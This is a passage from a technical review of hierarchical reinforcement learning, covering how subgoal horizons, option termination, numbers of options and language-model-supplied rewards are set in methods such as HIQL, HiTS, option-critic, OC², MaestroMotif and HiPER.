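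On one set of recordings from a large ant maze, HIQL succeeded in 88% of attempts. A flat agent that also learned a value function succeeded in 51%, and a hierarchy with subgoals only one step ahead succeeded in 49%. HIQL still succeeded in 87% without its learned subgoal codes, so they don't explain the gap.

After training, HIQL's higher level proposes a new subgoal at every step, so the target keeps moving ahead of the agent. The hyperparameter k therefore controls how far away a subgoal lies, not how long the agent pursues it. Park and colleagues found that holding each subgoal for longer made no significant difference. Changing k doesn't change the discount either, since HIQL always learns V one environment step at a time.

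*Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes choosing the subgoal again at every step as typical of hierarchical methods that learn goal-reaching from recordings. The agent is then not committed to any subgoal, so the designer doesn't need a rule for when one ends. The hierarchy still helps because each level deals with a shorter horizon.

### HIQL's successors in 2025 and 2026

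HIQL's higher level limited its performance on longer tasks. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, ran HIQL on eight difficult mazes from OGBench, and on many of them it succeeded in less than 20% of attempts. When they kept the trained lower level but replaced the higher level with an oracle that always set the subgoal to the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest path, success rose to around 90%.

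They traced the failures to the learned value function. Along near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps, its estimates were accurate close to the goal, but further away they often failed to rise steadily as the route approached the goal. A subgoal that made progress could therefore look worse than staying put.

The discount makes such mistakes likely. With γ = 0.99, a goal 500 steps away has a true value of −99.3, and moving 25 steps closer improves it by only 0.19. A 0.2% error in the estimate is enough to hide that progress.

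Ahn and colleagues' method, OTA, updates the higher level's value over n recorded steps at a time instead of one. A goal d steps away is then about d/n updates away. With n = 5, a goal 500 steps away has a value of −63.4, and moving 25 steps closer raises it by 1.9, or 3%.

Part of this improvement comes from the discount effect in the first table, because OTA applies the 0.99 discount once every five steps. A discount of 0.998 at every step would make the progress stand out about as well, but the estimate would still depend on a chain of 500 updates, and errors can build up along it. Ahn and colleagues report that OTA's values were more accurate at long range and that it beat the baselines on long mazes and image-based robot tasks. With OTA, the designer has to set n as well as k.

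*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets subgoals a fixed temporal distance ahead, as estimated by a learned function, instead of a fixed number of recorded steps. The two can differ a lot if the recorded agent wandered, since after 25 steps it may be only five steps' travel from where it began. The method uses the same distance, H_TD, to space the points on its planning graph, so H_TD replaces c as the constant to choose.

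Another approach is to keep moving a distant target closer until the lower level can reach it. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that one intermediate point may still be too far away, and that a fixed number of levels may not be enough as distances grow. If each round halved the distance, a target 100 steps away would be within 25 steps after two rounds, and one 800 steps away after five. The number of rounds can adapt to the task, but the method still needs some standard for when a target is close enough.

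Other recent methods keep k and choose it by type of task. In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), performance rises with k and levels off around 20 to 25. It may fall at much larger values, because distant subgoals are harder to reach and the recordings contain less evidence about them. The team uses a larger k for navigation than for manipulation, and says this rule needs no tuning for each task.

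*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* makes a similar distinction in its sensitivity test, using subgoal spacings of 10, 50 and 100 steps for navigation and 5, 10 and 20 for manipulation. The spacing mattered more in navigation, and the number of subgoals mattered more in manipulation. The paper leaves choosing the horizon automatically to future work. Setting the spacing by task type is a mild form of hand specification, since it requires someone to know what kind of task the agent faces but nothing about a particular maze.

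### Letting the higher level choose the duration

Options can learn when to end, and a goal-conditioned agent can also learn how long each subgoal should last. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021) identified a problem with HAC and proposed HiTS, which learns these durations.

HAC's lower level does best by reaching each subgoal as quickly as possible. This works well in a maze, but it causes trouble when a robot arm has to hit a tennis ball. The same subgoals may bring the racket to the ball on time early in training, but too soon once the arm gets faster. HAC's relabelling corrects the record of where the arm ended up, but the ball's position still depends on how long the movement took.

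In HiTS, the higher level outputs a target state g and a number of steps Δt, and the lower level keeps control for exactly Δt steps. The lower level observes how much time remains and receives a reward of 1 only if the state is close enough to g when the time runs out. The higher level receives the environment reward from those steps, minus a fixed penalty for issuing a subgoal.

Gürtler and colleagues prove that, with HAC's relabelling, the higher level's records stay valid as the lower level improves, provided the rest of the environment evolves independently of the agent. In tennis, the racket affects the ball, so this condition holds only between contacts. The higher level can compensate by timing a subgoal to coincide with the contact, and it learned to do so in the experiments.

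In a task where the agent had to trigger a moving platform at the right moment, HiTS reached a success rate of about 86%, while HAC levelled off at around 40%. In the tennis task, HiTS reached a success rate of about 40% within 20 million steps, while HAC got worse after about 1.5 million steps. HiTS also issued more subgoals around the moment of contact, when close control matters most.

HiTS learns how long each subgoal lasts, within limits that people set. A penalty for issuing subgoals discourages the higher level from issuing a new one at every step, and a maximum Δt prevents it from leaving the whole task to the lower level. The appendix to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* reports an automated search for the penalty and several training parameters in each environment, with 20 to 100 trials and 5 to 10 seeds per trial. HAC was tuned with the same kind of search,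 so the comparison is fair, but HiTS still needs tuning even though it learns the durations.

The team also set a budget of 10 subgoals on the platform task and drew 5% of all timed subgoals at random to improve exploration. They then varied the budget, shortening the maximum duration in proportion as the budget grew. HiTS did better with a slightly larger budget but worse with a much larger one.

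A timed subgoal can still continue after circumstances have changed. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022) adds a check to HiTS that runs at every step and can end the current subgoal early. This requires each level to have a reward defined at every environment step and a different form of discounting, so a designer who lets durations vary also has to change the objective.

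### How close is close enough

HAC's success threshold ε also affects how long a subgoal lasts, because the lower level can finish sooner if it doesn't have to get as close. *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2024) adapts this threshold during training. The method records how far the lower level ended up from its last 1,000 subgoals and sets the threshold for each variable at a chosen quantile of those errors, so the threshold tightens as the lower level becomes more precise. At the 0.1 quantile, only the closest tenth of recent attempts would have met the threshold for that variable.

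HAC was tested on the drawbridge task with the original thresholds multiplied by factors from 0.25 to 4. In this task, a ship that can't brake has to wait before it sets its sails. For the adaptive versions, the factor changes only the starting threshold. The table gives average success rates over five seeds.

| Threshold | × 0.25 | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 2 | × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 97.5% | 60.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
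| Adaptive, quantile 0.1 | 94.9% | 88.7% | 98.5% | 94.3% | 92.6% |
| Adaptive, quantile 0.5 | 0.7% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 9.9% | 19.9% |

Whether HAC solves the task depends on the fixed threshold. A tighter threshold may help because it takes longer to satisfy, which makes the ship wait, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The starting threshold hardly matters to the adaptive method if the quantile is right, but with the wrong quantile the method fails at every starting threshold.

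Bortkiewicz and colleagues report better results in 7 of 8 combinations of task and algorithm at the original thresholds, but this count uses the best of three quantiles for each combination. The exception was HiTS on the platform task, where success fell from 86% to between 62% and 76%. Looking back over 50 subgoals instead of 1,000 raised success to 99%. Bortkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that no single quantile or window length works everywhere, so both must still be set by trial and error. The method does save some work by replacing a separate threshold for each variable with a single quantile.

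| Method | What becomes flexible | What people still set |
|---|---|---|
| HIQL | A new subgoal at every step after training | Distance k: 3, 25 or 50 |
| OTA | Number of steps in each value update | n and k |
| *Graph-Assisted Stitching* | Number of recorded steps to a subgoal | Temporal distance H_TD |
| HiTS | Duration of each subgoal | Maximum duration, charge per subgoal, subgoal budget, share of random subgoals |
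| Adaptive threshold | How close counts as success | Quantile, window length, starting threshold |

### Choosing again before a subgoal ends

HIQL's agents do well without committing to their subgoals. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, October 2026) examines more generally what an agent loses by committing. It considers an agent whose subtasks and lower-level policies stay fixed. The agent can either run each subtask until its own ending rule applies, which the paper calls semi-Markov execution, or choose a subtask again at every step, called Markov execution. The designer can train the higher level to be optimal for either mode.

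They illustrate the four combinations with a small grid in which each step gives a reward of -1. On one square, the agent has a 50% chance of being moved somewhere else, after which a different subtask may be better. The table shows the expected returns.

| Higher level trained for | Runs each subtask to its end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Running subtasks to their end | −12 | −11 |
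| Choosing at every step | −14 | −8 |

An agent trained to commit to each subgoal takes one fewer step on average if it can switch subgoals early after training. Allowing early switches during training as well saves three more steps. The −14 arises because the higher level was trained with early switching allowed and then can't do it.

The main theorem shows that this ordering holds for two-level hierarchies in general, although some of the gaps may be zero. The higher level can always pick the current subtask again, so being able to switch does no harm if the higher level evaluates the alternatives correctly. Researchers have known since the original 1999 work on options that interrupting an option can help. Liu and Jing distinguish the loss caused by committing after training from the loss caused by training for commitment, and extend the analysis to deeper hierarchies. Deeper hierarchies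 need an extra condition on which subtasks each level can call, and the paper gives a counterexample in which the ordering fails without it.

The theorem compares exact optima, which a trained network only approximates. It also assumes that the state determines when a subtask ends, so a fixed interval of c steps meets this assumption only if the state includes a clock. Liu and Jing therefore also tested trained agents, by training HAC in the usual way and then letting it choose a new subgoal at every step. Over ten seeds, the success rate rose from 49% to 72% in a randomised ant-reaching task, but by two or three percentage points in three other tasks, where the gains were often smaller than the variation between seeds.

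They also trained option-critic agents with eight options in a four-room grid where moves sometimes slip. When moves slipped with probability one third, agents that ran each option to its end took 28.9 steps on average to reach the goal. Letting the same agents choose at every step reduced this to 23.4, and training the higher level for choosing at every step reduced it to 16.8. But agents that chose at every step from the start of training did worse. Committing to a subtask helps an agent explore, and an interrupted subtask may leave the lower level without a complete attempt to learn from.

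In theory, a two-level agent with a well-trained higher level gains nothing from committing to a subgoal after training, and doing so can do harm when chance events are common. The reason to use an interval is to help training, and a 2019 study found that any interval above one step was enough. Liu and Jing's framework lets the designer choose separately how the agent collects data, which mode it trains for and how it runs afterwards. One version also needs a set time to switch modes, which was episode 500 in their four-room experiments.

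## How many options there are and when they end

Liu and Jing gave their option-critic agents eight options, and the agents learned what each option did and when it ended. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) presents this as the method's main advantage: "we only need to specify the number of desired options". The agent is meant to learn the rest from the environment reward.

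### Learning options from the environment reward

Besides its K options and the higher level, an option-critic agent has a critic, which estimates how much environment reward will follow. Q(s, o) is the expected discounted reward from state s if option o is running, and V(s) is the expected reward if the higher level chooses afresh in s. Each environment step leads to one round of updates:

1. The running option o picks an action a. The environment returns a reward r and a new state s′.
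2. The critic moves its estimate for taking a under o towards r + γ[(1 − β)Q(s′, o) + β · max Q(s′, o′)], where β is the probability that o ends in s′ and the maximum runs over all K options. The bracket averages the value of carrying on and the value of choosing again.
3. The policy of o makes a more likely, in proportion to its estimated value.
4. The termination function's parameters ϑ change in proportion to −(∂β/∂ϑ) · A(s′, o), where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′). If carrying on looks worse than choosing again, A is negative and β rises. If it looks better, β falls.
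5. If o ends, the higher level picks the option with the highest value, or occasionally a random one.

Bacon and colleagues see an advantage in their method over those that give every option its own reward, because an option trained that way can earn more of that reward without helping with the task. The designer still fixes the number of options (K), the learning rates and the amount of exploration, and lets every option start in any state. Bacon and colleagues call this last choice perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of their work.

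### From two options to eight

| Task | K | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 4 and 8 | Options tended to end near doorways |
| Pinball | 2, 3 and 4 | Near-optimal options within 40 episodes for every K |
| Four Atari games | 8 | Better than the deep Q-network in three games |
| Seaquest (Atari) | 2 | One option for going up, one for going down |

In Pinball, where the agent steers a ball past obstacles, varying the number of options between two and four made little difference. The Atari agents used eight options and the same settings in all four games. The number of options seems to have more effect on how they divide up the behaviour. With two options in Seaquest, a submarine game, the division was easy to interpret, but Bacon and colleagues don't report that agent's score, so it can't be compared with the eight-option agent's.

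K, the number of options, looks more like an ordinary hyperparameter than a hand specification, because a value such as eight encodes no knowledge of the task. Changing K affects how much practice each option gets, since the agent updates only the running option's policy. With eight options in equal use, each would get an eighth of the practice, although the Atari options share most of their network. Changing K doesn't affect which behaviours the agent can learn, because any single option could in principle carry out the whole task.

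An agent can also learn about many options in parallel from the same experience, which is called intra-option learning. Updating all the options at once would make a large K less wasteful, but a person would still have to choose K. In their overview of the field, Klissarov and colleagues list learning about several behaviours at once among the remaining challenges.

### Two ways for options to collapse

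Because one option can solve the whole task, the agent may stop using its options as separate skills. Every option may end after a single step, so the agent behaves like a flat agent despite its added complexity, or one option may run for the whole episode while the others go unused. According to *Attention Option-Critic*, the option-critic ends up with either one dominant option or frequent switching between options.

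The learning objective permits both a single option that lasts the whole task and a new choice at every step, because it counts only the environment reward, which depends on the primitive actions. Suppose the best route to a goal takes 20 steps. The agent could follow it with one 20-step option, four five-step options, or a new choice at every step. The moves and the return are the same in each case, so the objective does not favor the four options.

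The termination update also favours short options. If the higher level always picks the option with the highest value, V equals that value, so A = Q − V is zero for the best option and negative for the others. The update can therefore make an option more likely to end but never less likely. Because the estimates fluctuate during training, every option will sometimes look slightly worse than another and become more likely to end. The higher level's occasional random choices lower V a little, but probably not enough to offset this.

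The environment reward can't correct the drift, since a flat policy can already choose the best action in every state. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) also says that options trained only for return tend to disappear in the long run. One option probably comes to dominate because it is slightly better than the rest early on. The higher level then picks it more often, so it gets more practice and the others fall further behind.

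Bacon and colleagues had already noticed that options tend to get shorter during training. In their Atari agents, they added 0.01 to the advantage, A, so that an option within 0.01 of the best becomes less likely to end. In some experiments they also penalised the agent for switching options. They therefore had to specify slightly more than the number of options, K.

### Charging the agent for ending an option

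Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, gave this margin a justification. They start from bounded rationality, the idea that a decision-maker with limited resources should take the cost of thinking into account. Following an option is cheap, whereas choosing one takes thought, so the agent pays a deliberation cost η whenever an option ends. The termination update then becomes proportional to

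−(∂β/∂ϑ) · (A(s′, o) + η)

Suppose the current option is worse than the best one by 0.01, so A = −0.01. Without a cost, the update makes the option more likely to end. With η = 0.02, the bracket is −0.01 + 0.02 = +0.01 and the option becomes less likely to end, so the agent learns to keep an option that it estimates is worse than the best one. It learns to drop the option only if the gap exceeds 0.02.

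Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its discounted duration is 1/(1 − γκ), according to Harb and colleagues. For γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, this is about 9 steps, so a cost of 0.02 comes to roughly 0.002 per step, compared with the full 0.02 for options that last a single step.

The constant η thus reflects the designer's view of how long skills should last, but in units of reward instead of steps. If the designer multiplied all the rewards by ten, the gap of 0.01 would become 0.1, and a cost of 0.02 would no longer preserve the option. A fixed subgoal interval is easier to interpret because ten steps is the same length in any task. *Attention Option-Critic* also describes the deliberation cost as hard to interpret.

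The theory explains why a deliberation cost might make sense, but Harb and colleagues set its size, η, by tuning. They chose the range of η to suit the scale of the values in their games and didn't measure how much computation a choice takes. In their agent, one network outputs the option values, policies and termination probabilities, so choosing again probably takes very little computation.

They tested it on four Atari games. Without a cost for ending an option, the probability of ending one quickly rose to 100%. The table gives final scores for agents that considered only the immediate cost.

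| η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A cost (η) of 0.02 gave the best score in all four games, which suggests that one constant can serve several tasks. When the agents also took later costs into account, the best η differed between games. It was 0.025 in Amidar and Asterix, 0.015 in Breakout and 0.03 in Hero. In Asterix, the score fell from 8,700 to 2,450 when η rose from 0.025 to 0.03.

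The paper gives one score for each setting and no measure of variation between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The benefit in Hero is less likely to be chance, because eight of the nine settings with a cost scored above 13,000. The ninth, which had the smallest cost, scored 0.

The penalty for switching options also produced options that make sense to a human observer. In Amidar, where the player has to cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the options ended mostly at intersections. The designer had set the size of the penalty but had not told the agent that intersections matter. The agent learned where switching was worthwhile during training.

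### Letting the agent set the cost

A 2025 method by Leal, Melchiades and Ramos replaces the fixed cost with one that shrinks towards zero as an option lasts longer. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, object that a long-lasting option isn't necessarily a good one. Their method, OC², trains a network to predict a cost for each state and option, with the target

max(0, Q(s, o) − the highest Q(s, o′) among the other options)

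If the current option is the best by 0.03, the agent loses 0.03 by ending it. If another option is better by 0.01, the agent loses nothing by ending the current one, so the agent in the earlier example would now learn to switch.

Ammoura and colleagues also show why the agent can't learn the cost by maximising its return. If its behaviour stays the same, a cost can only lower the return, so the best cost is always zero. OC² therefore needs a separate training objective for the cost. Instead of setting the cost by hand, the designer supplies the rule that an option should persist while it is clearly the best.

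The comparison used the four-room task, with four options and ten random seeds. Every agent reached the goal in every test episode, so the useful measure is how directly it got there.

| Method | Steps to the goal | Steps per option | Endings per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Fixed cost of 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 | 18.5 |
| Fixed cost of 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Cost based on duration | 68.7 | 27.3 | 1.6 |
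| OC² | 19.1 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

The agent without a cost chose an option at almost every step, while the duration-based cost produced very long options and the longest routes. OC² found the shortest routes with options that lasted only three steps on average. Making options last longer is therefore a poor goal in itself. The fixed costs did slightly worse than no cost, but results varied so much between seeds that the order of those three agents means little.

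OC² also adapted faster in Pinball when the goal moved after 250 episodes. It succeeded in 52% of the next ten episodes, compared with 18% for the fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based one. The fixed-cost result is open to question, however, because reaching the goal earns 10,000 points and the fixed cost was 0.02. Unless the agent rescales its rewards, which the paper doesn't mention, such a small cost could hardly affect its decisions. Ammoura and colleagues say they used the fixed costs that performed best overall, but a cost in proportion to Pinball's rewards would have made the comparison fairer. OC² avoids this problem because its cost automatically has the same scale as the values.

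OC² depends on the critic to rank the options correctly, and it is not known whether its coupled updates converge. Its cost would also vanish if all the options became near copies of one another, because the gaps between their values would be close to zero. The designer still chooses K and how fast the cost adapts.

### What an option should be good for

Klissarov and colleagues explain that there are too many combinations of starting rules, policies and ending rules to search without further restrictions. They describe design principles that researchers use to narrow the search, such as giving each option its own objective, usually an intrinsic reward, although the option-critic does not use separate objectives.

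Another approach is to constrain where options may start and when they end, for instance by stopping them after H steps. An option can also end with probability 1/H at every step, which gives the same average length without counting steps. Lengths then vary considerably. At H = 10, about 35% of options would last longer than ten steps.

These principles leave open which objectives the options should have. Researchers have designed options to solve the task, differ from one another, reproduce recorded behaviour, help exploration or transfer to new tasks. An option that helps an agent explore a building may be of little use once the agent knows where the goal is. Many methods target bottlenecks such as doorways, but Klissarov and colleagues find that researchers generally don't understand well how reaching them helps an agent earn more reward or plan faster. Harb and colleagues held that good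 options let an agent learn and plan faster, but they needed the constant η to turn this criterion into an algorithm.

### Options from the layout of the environment

Laplacian methods derive each option's objective from the way states connect. They treat the states as points on a graph, with a link wherever the agent can move from one to another in a single step. The normalised graph Laplacian is

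L = D^(−1/2) (D − A) D^(−1/2)

where the matrix A records the links and D the number of links at each state. An eigenvector e of L assigns a number to every state. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues capture the large-scale layout, such as two rooms joined by a doorway.

An eigenoption is a skill built from one eigenvector, e. Its intrinsic reward for moving from s to s′ is e(s′) − e(s), and it ends when no action is expected to add more of this reward. For example, in a corridor of three squares, the second eigenvector is (−0.71, 0, 0.71). Each step to the right gives a reward of 0.71, so the option moves the agent to the right-hand end and stops. In the two rooms, the corresponding option would take the agent through the doorway.

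The designer doesn't have to tell the agent about the doorway but still has to choose how many eigenvectors to use, and a graph with 100 states has 100 of them. According to Klissarov and colleagues, Jinnai and colleagues argued in 2019 that one option based on the second eigenvector is enough because, loosely speaking, it minimises the time a higher level choosing at random takes to visit every state. That argument settles the number if the aim is to cover the environment.

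Large environments have too many states to list, so later methods train a network to approximate a chosen number of eigenvectors. One 2023 version ends its options with probability 1/H at every step, so the designer must also set H. The graph also leaves out the environment reward. In 2025, Tse and colleagues built the reward into the representation, and the resulting options changed how the agent explored around areas with negative rewards.

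### A fixed list of skills, or a list that grows

DIAYN, a 2019 method by Eysenbach and colleagues, can learn a fixed list of skills without any environment reward. The agent picks a skill z at random and follows its policy, while a second network q tries to guess from the current state which skill is running. If all K skills are equally likely, the skill earns the intrinsic reward

log q(z | s) + log K

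With six skills and natural logarithms, a skill earns a reward of 1.79 in a state where the network identifies it with certainty, and 0 where the network assigns all six skills equal probability. The skills therefore learn to visit different states. The number of skills, K, determines how finely they divide the environment, and the designer sets it before anyone knows what the skills will be.

Skill chaining adds options as it needs them. It learns them backwards from the goal:

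1. The agent learns an option that reaches the goal, and estimates the states from which this option usually succeeds.
2. Those states become the subgoal of a new option.
3. The agent repeats the process until some option is likely to succeed from the starting state.

The number of options depends on the task and on the limits the designer sets. If the route to the goal takes 200 steps and an option may last at most 50, the chain needs at least four options, or at least eight if the limit is 25. The designer also sets the probability of success above which a state counts as a good starting point. The agent needs another way to reach the goal for the first time, such as an exploration policy or demonstrations.

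| Method | How it determines the number of options | Constants that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Option-critic with a deliberation cost | The designer sets K | K, η |
| OC² | The designer sets K | K, learning rate for the cost |
| Eigenoptions | One per chosen eigenvector | Number of eigenvectors, often H |
| DIAYN | The designer sets K | K |
| Skill chaining | Adds options until the chain reaches the start | Time limit, success thresholds |

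Recent work has made more progress on when options end than on how many there should be. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) still sets the number of options in the option-critic as a hyperparameter, and OC² used four in both of its environments. Neither method learns this number from the environment reward.

*Option Discovery Using LLM-guided Semantic Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to choosing the number automatically. Its robot starts with no options in its set and uses a general-purpose option to explore until it reaches a subgoal. After a predefined number of successes, it learns a new option from those attempts. It then adds an option for reaching the states where the new one can start, and repeats the process. Training now determines the number of options, but the result depends on how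 many successes the designer requires for each new option. Each option also still runs for a predefined time.

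## When a language model supplies the subgoals or rewards

An option-critic agent has to discover every useful skill by trial and error, even if thousands of people have written guides to the game it is playing. Language models have learned from such guides, so they can propose subgoals or judge progress before the agent has earned any reward. In their 2025 overview, Klissarov and colleagues describe four ways to use this knowledge:

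1. **Similarity to a description.** One network converts the agent's view into a vector w(s), and another converts a goal in words into a vector u(g). The reward is their dot product, which is highest when the view fits the words. MineCLIP, a 2022 system for the game Minecraft, scores the last 16 video frames in this way.
2. **Feedback.** A model either answers whether the agent has reached the goal or picks the better of two situations. In the second case, a separate network learns a reward from many such choices.
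3. **Reward code.** The model writes a program that computes the reward. In Eureka, a 2024 system, it sees a task description and parts of the simulator's source code, and writes several candidates. Eureka trains an agent on each one and returns the best candidates to the model with their training statistics.
4. **Direct control.** The model is itself the policy. It can state a subgoal in words and then output the actions, or a program, to carry it out.

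All four methods depend on the model encoding some knowledge of the environment, and each leaves a different part of the design to people. Similarity scores are noisy, so some methods set the reward to zero below a hand-picked threshold. It is also unclear which pretrained network gives the best scores. A yes-or-no answer, like HAC's success test, gives no credit for getting closer, whereas preferences can produce a graded reward. Reward code needs named variables, such as an object's position, so someone must first make them available. In the overview's outlines of the similarity and reward-code methods, each skill also ends after a fixed number of steps.

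### How MaestroMotif turns descriptions into skills

Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, combined preferences with generated code. They tested the system in NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon with many levels, side branches, shops and altars. It uses two sizes of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024:

1. The team describes five skills in words. The Discoverer explores a level, the Descender and Ascender find stairs, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to identify cursed items.
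2. For each skill, the smaller model compares pairs of recorded game situations and picks the one that better fits the description. A network learns a reward from these choices.
3. The larger model writes code for when each skill may start, when it stops, and which skill to practise next.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the five skills on their rewards, without the game's score or any task reward.
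5. For a new task, the larger model writes a program that picks among the finished skills. Nothing is retrained.

The reward network outputs a number r(s) for each situation. Training adjusts these numbers so that the probability of preferring s₁ to s₂,

e^r(s₁) / (e^r(s₁) + e^r(s₂))

matches the model's choices. If one situation scores 2 points higher than another, for example, the probability is 88%.

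Before the agent receives r(s), the team sets it to zero unless it is in the top 15% of values for that skill, or the top 5% for the Discoverer. They then divide it by N³, where N counts how often the same observation has come up in the last 20 steps, so a second occurrence is worth an eighth of the first. These constants stop the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but none of them appears in a prompt.

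| Part | What people wrote | What the models supplied | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill rewards | Five descriptions, a shared prompt, the choice of game information, thresholds and the exponent | Choices between pairs of situations | Removing game information; removing human recordings |
| Start and stop rules | Which skills need a start rule; that a shop or altar interrupts any other skill | Code that recognises shops and altars | No separate ablation |
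| Practice schedule | Explore the first few levels, going down and then back up | Code that picks the next skill | Practising each skill in separate episodes |
| Plan for a new task | The task, the dungeon's layout and, for at least one task, the steps | Code that picks skills | Size of the coding model; letting it correct its code |

In the original MaestroMotif paper, the team chose and described the skills, although the overview's outline has a language model describe them. The list of skills limits everything the agent can do later. The team also designed the test tasks, drawing on a guide for players and the original NetHack benchmark. Three of the six basic tasks involve trading in shops or identifying items at altars, which the Merchant and Worshipper skills are trained to do. The paper doesn't say whether the skills or the tasks came first, but it advises designers to choose skills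 with the eventual behaviour in mind.

The instructions for individual tasks can also be detailed. One task is to discover a side branch called the Gnomish Mines, eat there when hungry, and then reach the Delphi, a level deep in the main dungeon. The prompt lists where the branch begins and which existing functions lead to it, and includes instructions to find food by running the Discoverer in the Mines and then head straight for the Delphi. People therefore supplied most of the plan that the model turned into code.

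### What MaestroMotif achieved and what affected it

The table gives success rates for reaching three places in the dungeon. The similarity, single-reward and flat agents trained separately for each task. The flat agent received the task reward and the game's score.

| Task | MaestroMotif | Llama choosing each action | One reward from preferences | One reward from similarity | Flat agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
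| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 0.1% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif also completed 7% to 25% of attempts at three longer tasks, including the one with the meal in the Mines. None of the other language-guided agents completed any of them. The MaestroMotif averages cover the nine combinations of three skill-training runs and three sets of generated programs.

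Its prompts contain a lot of knowledge about NetHack, so the team gave the same information to two of the other agents. On the Gnomish Mines, the agent that used Llama to choose each action rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the agent with one preference-based reward stayed at 9%. The information evidently did little for an agent that couldn't divide the work into skills.

The information in the prompts about each game situation had a large effect. Early experiments used only the game's text messages, which gave too little context to separate the skills. The team added the player's statistics, including the dungeon level, and how they had changed over the last 100 steps. Leaving out the statistics reduced performance to almost 30% of the full system's, and including them without the changes was similarly harmful. The changes help distinguish, for instance, a player who is hungry after a large meal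 from one who was recently fainting.

Larger coding models also produced better results. Letting the model test and correct its program helped the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, but made no significant difference to the smaller ones. Some choices outside the prompts mattered just as much. Performance collapsed when the team gave each skill its own output layer instead of giving a shared network the active skill as an input. Training each skill in separate episodes left most of them unable to maximise their own rewards, perhaps because the other skills no longer brought the Merchant skill to a shop.

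### Turns, plans and subgoals in language-model agents

MaestroMotif's language models stay fixed while a separate network learns to play. Other work trains the language model with reinforcement learning, and its designers have to decide what counts as a higher-level step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how such methods assign credit, traces the approach to ArCHer, a 2024 system for tasks with many turns. ArCHer treats each complete response as one higher-level action. A critic learns the value of whole responses, and the model then learns which tokens (words or pieces of words) to produce within them. The conversation format determines where each turn ends, so no one has to choose a subgoal interval. ArCHer also has no subgoals, because its higher level only evaluates what the single policy produces.

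Another method in the survey, PilotRL, trains in three stages, first on parts of a plan, then on individual steps, and then on tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes HICRA, which concentrates training on the tokens that express planning. Its designers had found that ordinary training improves routine procedures first and strategy later. This suggests that some hierarchy develops without a separate higher level, although HICRA still needs a way to tell planning tokens from the rest.

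*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more explicit hierarchy. At every turn, a single language model outputs a decision to keep or replace its current subgoal, the subgoal in words, and an action. People wrote the template that requires these three parts, but the model chooses the subgoals and how long each one lasts. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the first subgoal might be to find the cup.

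HiPER has no separate intrinsic reward, and nothing checks whether the model has achieved its subgoal. All credit comes from the environment reward. Two value estimates divide it between the levels:

- V_high(s) is the expected return if the model proposes a new subgoal in state s.
- V_low(s, o) is the expected return if it continues with subgoal o.

For a subgoal that lasts n turns, the higher level learns from the discounted rewards during those turns plus γⁿ·V_high at the switch to the next subgoal. Because the discount depends on n, a longer subgoal doesn't extend the higher level's horizon, unlike in HIRO. The lower level learns from V_low at each turn except the subgoal's last, which uses V_high to link one subgoal to the next.

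The decision to switch has its own learning signal:

(q − β) · [V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)]

where q is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it didn't, and β is the probability of switching. Suppose β is 0.2, a new subgoal is worth 0.6 and the current one 0.5. If the model switches, the signal is 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.08, and switching becomes more likely. If it keeps the subgoal, the signal is −0.02, and keeping becomes less likely.

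HiPER compares keeping the current subgoal with the average result of proposing a new one. Proposing a new one can be worse, so this rule avoids the option-critic's bias towards short options. In training, the model switched subgoals more often at first and later kept them for several turns.

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5, a 2024 language model, averaged over three seeds. PPO is a standard training method, and GiGPO was the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

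| Task and model size | PPO | GiGPO | HiPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 68.2% | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 82.8% | 90.8% | 97.4% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 51.5% | 67.4% | 71.4% |
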